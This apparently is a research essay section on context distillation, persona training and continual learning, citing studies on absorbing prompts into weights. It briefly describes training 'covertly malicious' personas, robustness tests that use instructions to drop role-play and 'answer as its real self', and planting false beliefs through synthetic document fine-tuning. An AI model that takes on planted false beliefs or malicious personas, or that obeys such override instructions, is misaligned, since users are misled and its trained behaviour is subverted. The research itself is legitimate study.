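If a student matches its teacher, one fixed change of weights can reproduce the context's effect on the questions tested. This is a stronger result than the implicit-update theorem, which needs a different change for every query. But the student matches because it was trained to, so the match doesn't show whether the context was already acting like a change of weights. It also doesn't show whether the context changed the teacher's beliefs or only led it to role-play, because the student would be trained on the same answers in either case.

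A student can also match its teacher for the wrong reason. Snell and colleagues trained a model to perform a task whenever it saw that task's number, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. With the right number the model was 68% accurate, but with the wrong number it still did the same task 61% of the time. Each task had come with its own kind of text, and the model had mostly learned to identify the task from the text, which a test with the same pairings would not have revealed. When they mixed the texts across tasks, accuracy with the right number was 70%, and the model did the same task with the wrong number only 16% of the time.

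One way to test whether the student's weights have fully absorbed a prompt is to give it the prompt again, which should then make no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tried this in 14 combinations of model and task, including medical questions, simple games and mathematics. In eight of them, the prompt lowered the student's accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. In others the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had not absorbed all of it.

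This probably happens because the loss compares the copies only when the student has no context, so the student's behaviour with the context can drift. Wang and colleagues added a second term that penalises the student for answering differently when the prompt is restored. The share of correct answers that became wrong with the prompt fell by 7.2 percentage points on average. They tested system prompts and hints on models with at most 8 billion parameters. The same check would be worth running after distilling hundreds of thousands of tokens.

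### Do distilled characters resist challenge?

If distillation only moved an effect from the prompt into the weights, a distilled persona should break as easily as a prompted one. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open Character Training* with 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and covertly malicious ones. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements and put them in the system prompt of a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air. They then used DPO to train three smaller models to prefer the teacher's replies over their own. In a second stage, each model generated 10,000 reflections on its new character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was then trained on them.

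One test of robustness added instructions to 500 ordinary requests, such as telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A separate classifier then judged which persona, if any, the answers still showed. Models with the persona only in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering preserved the persona well in two models and poorly in the third. The trained models kept their personas best on average, and the second stage of training improved on distillation alone.

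In another test, the original model answered a request in its usual manner, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The scores show how reliably the classifier recognised the persona in the second reply, with 1 as perfect:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and self-written text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

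A single earlier reply in the context was enough to pull the distilled models back towards the old assistant some of the time.

So writing a persona into the weights can make it firmer than the prompt it came from, and the extra firmness comes from the training. However, the teacher was a different and larger model, so the students were not copying their own prompted behaviour. The test also somewhat favours training because, as with Slocum and colleagues' warning about false fine-tuning, only the prompted model can see in its context what it is told to drop.

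For beliefs, the evidence is more indirect. SDF models hold planted claims more firmly than prompted models do, even the model Sutradhar and Roger trained to trust its prompt, but SDF does not train a model to copy a prompted model's answers. A direct test would distil the prompted copy that believed the false Kansas result into a student, then argue with the student. The result would depend on the conversations used for distillation. If they included arguments, a faithful student would learn to back down, because the teacher did. If they were all friendly questions, the training would not determine how the student responds to argument, and a student that held firm would differ from its teacher.

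### Learning on the job

Much of the current interest in these methods comes from a dispute about continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after release. People learn a job over months, but a deployed model normally starts each session with the same weights. To help it build on experience, developers can either give it a record of everything so far or update its weights.

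*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, argues that the leading laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data, which is what models encounter at work. It attributes to those laboratories a general outlook that favors context, and it lays out the case for that outlook before disputing it. According to that case, employees often take six months to become useful, so a model whose context window could hold those six months would not need new weights. Training uses data very inefficiently, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The case therefore rests on how well the model learns within a session, which has been improving.

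Six months has 125 working days, which would come to 3.75 million tokens at a guess of 30,000 a day. That is several times the usual window of a million tokens, but within the 10 million claimed for Protea. Screen recordings would take far more tokens.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Either route could count as a solution. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle.

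Others insist on changing the weights. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that an agent's approximations always need updating because the world is so much more complex than the agent, and Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026), Yu Sun and Yejin Choi, who worked on the test-time training model, argue for using context as training data. Their research paper compares this to taking a first course in machine learning, from which a student years later remembers the intuition but not the lecturer's words. *vSFT* (2026) points out that people improve through changes in neural connections, not an ever-growing context.

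The analogy with people is only weak evidence about which method works better in a transformer, whose memory for the text in its window is far more exact than ours. The experiments suggest that the better method depends on the task. An assistant that has to remember which invoice a client disputed in March needs the text, or something close to it, since one pass of training would probably lose the number. An assistant that has to pick up a firm's general way of writing might do better with training, especially once the record outgrows the window. Repeated updates also cause forgetting, and solving that problem would considerably strengthen the case for writing context into the weights. Google Research is also working on it, with a method for retaining knowledge that it calls *The sleep framework*.

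Some systems already combine context with weight updates. In *vSFT*, a supervisor gives an agent verbal feedback, and a hypernetwork converts it into a LoRA that updates the agent's weights as it works. People can store and edit the feedback as ordinary language, and the system turns it into weights only when needed.
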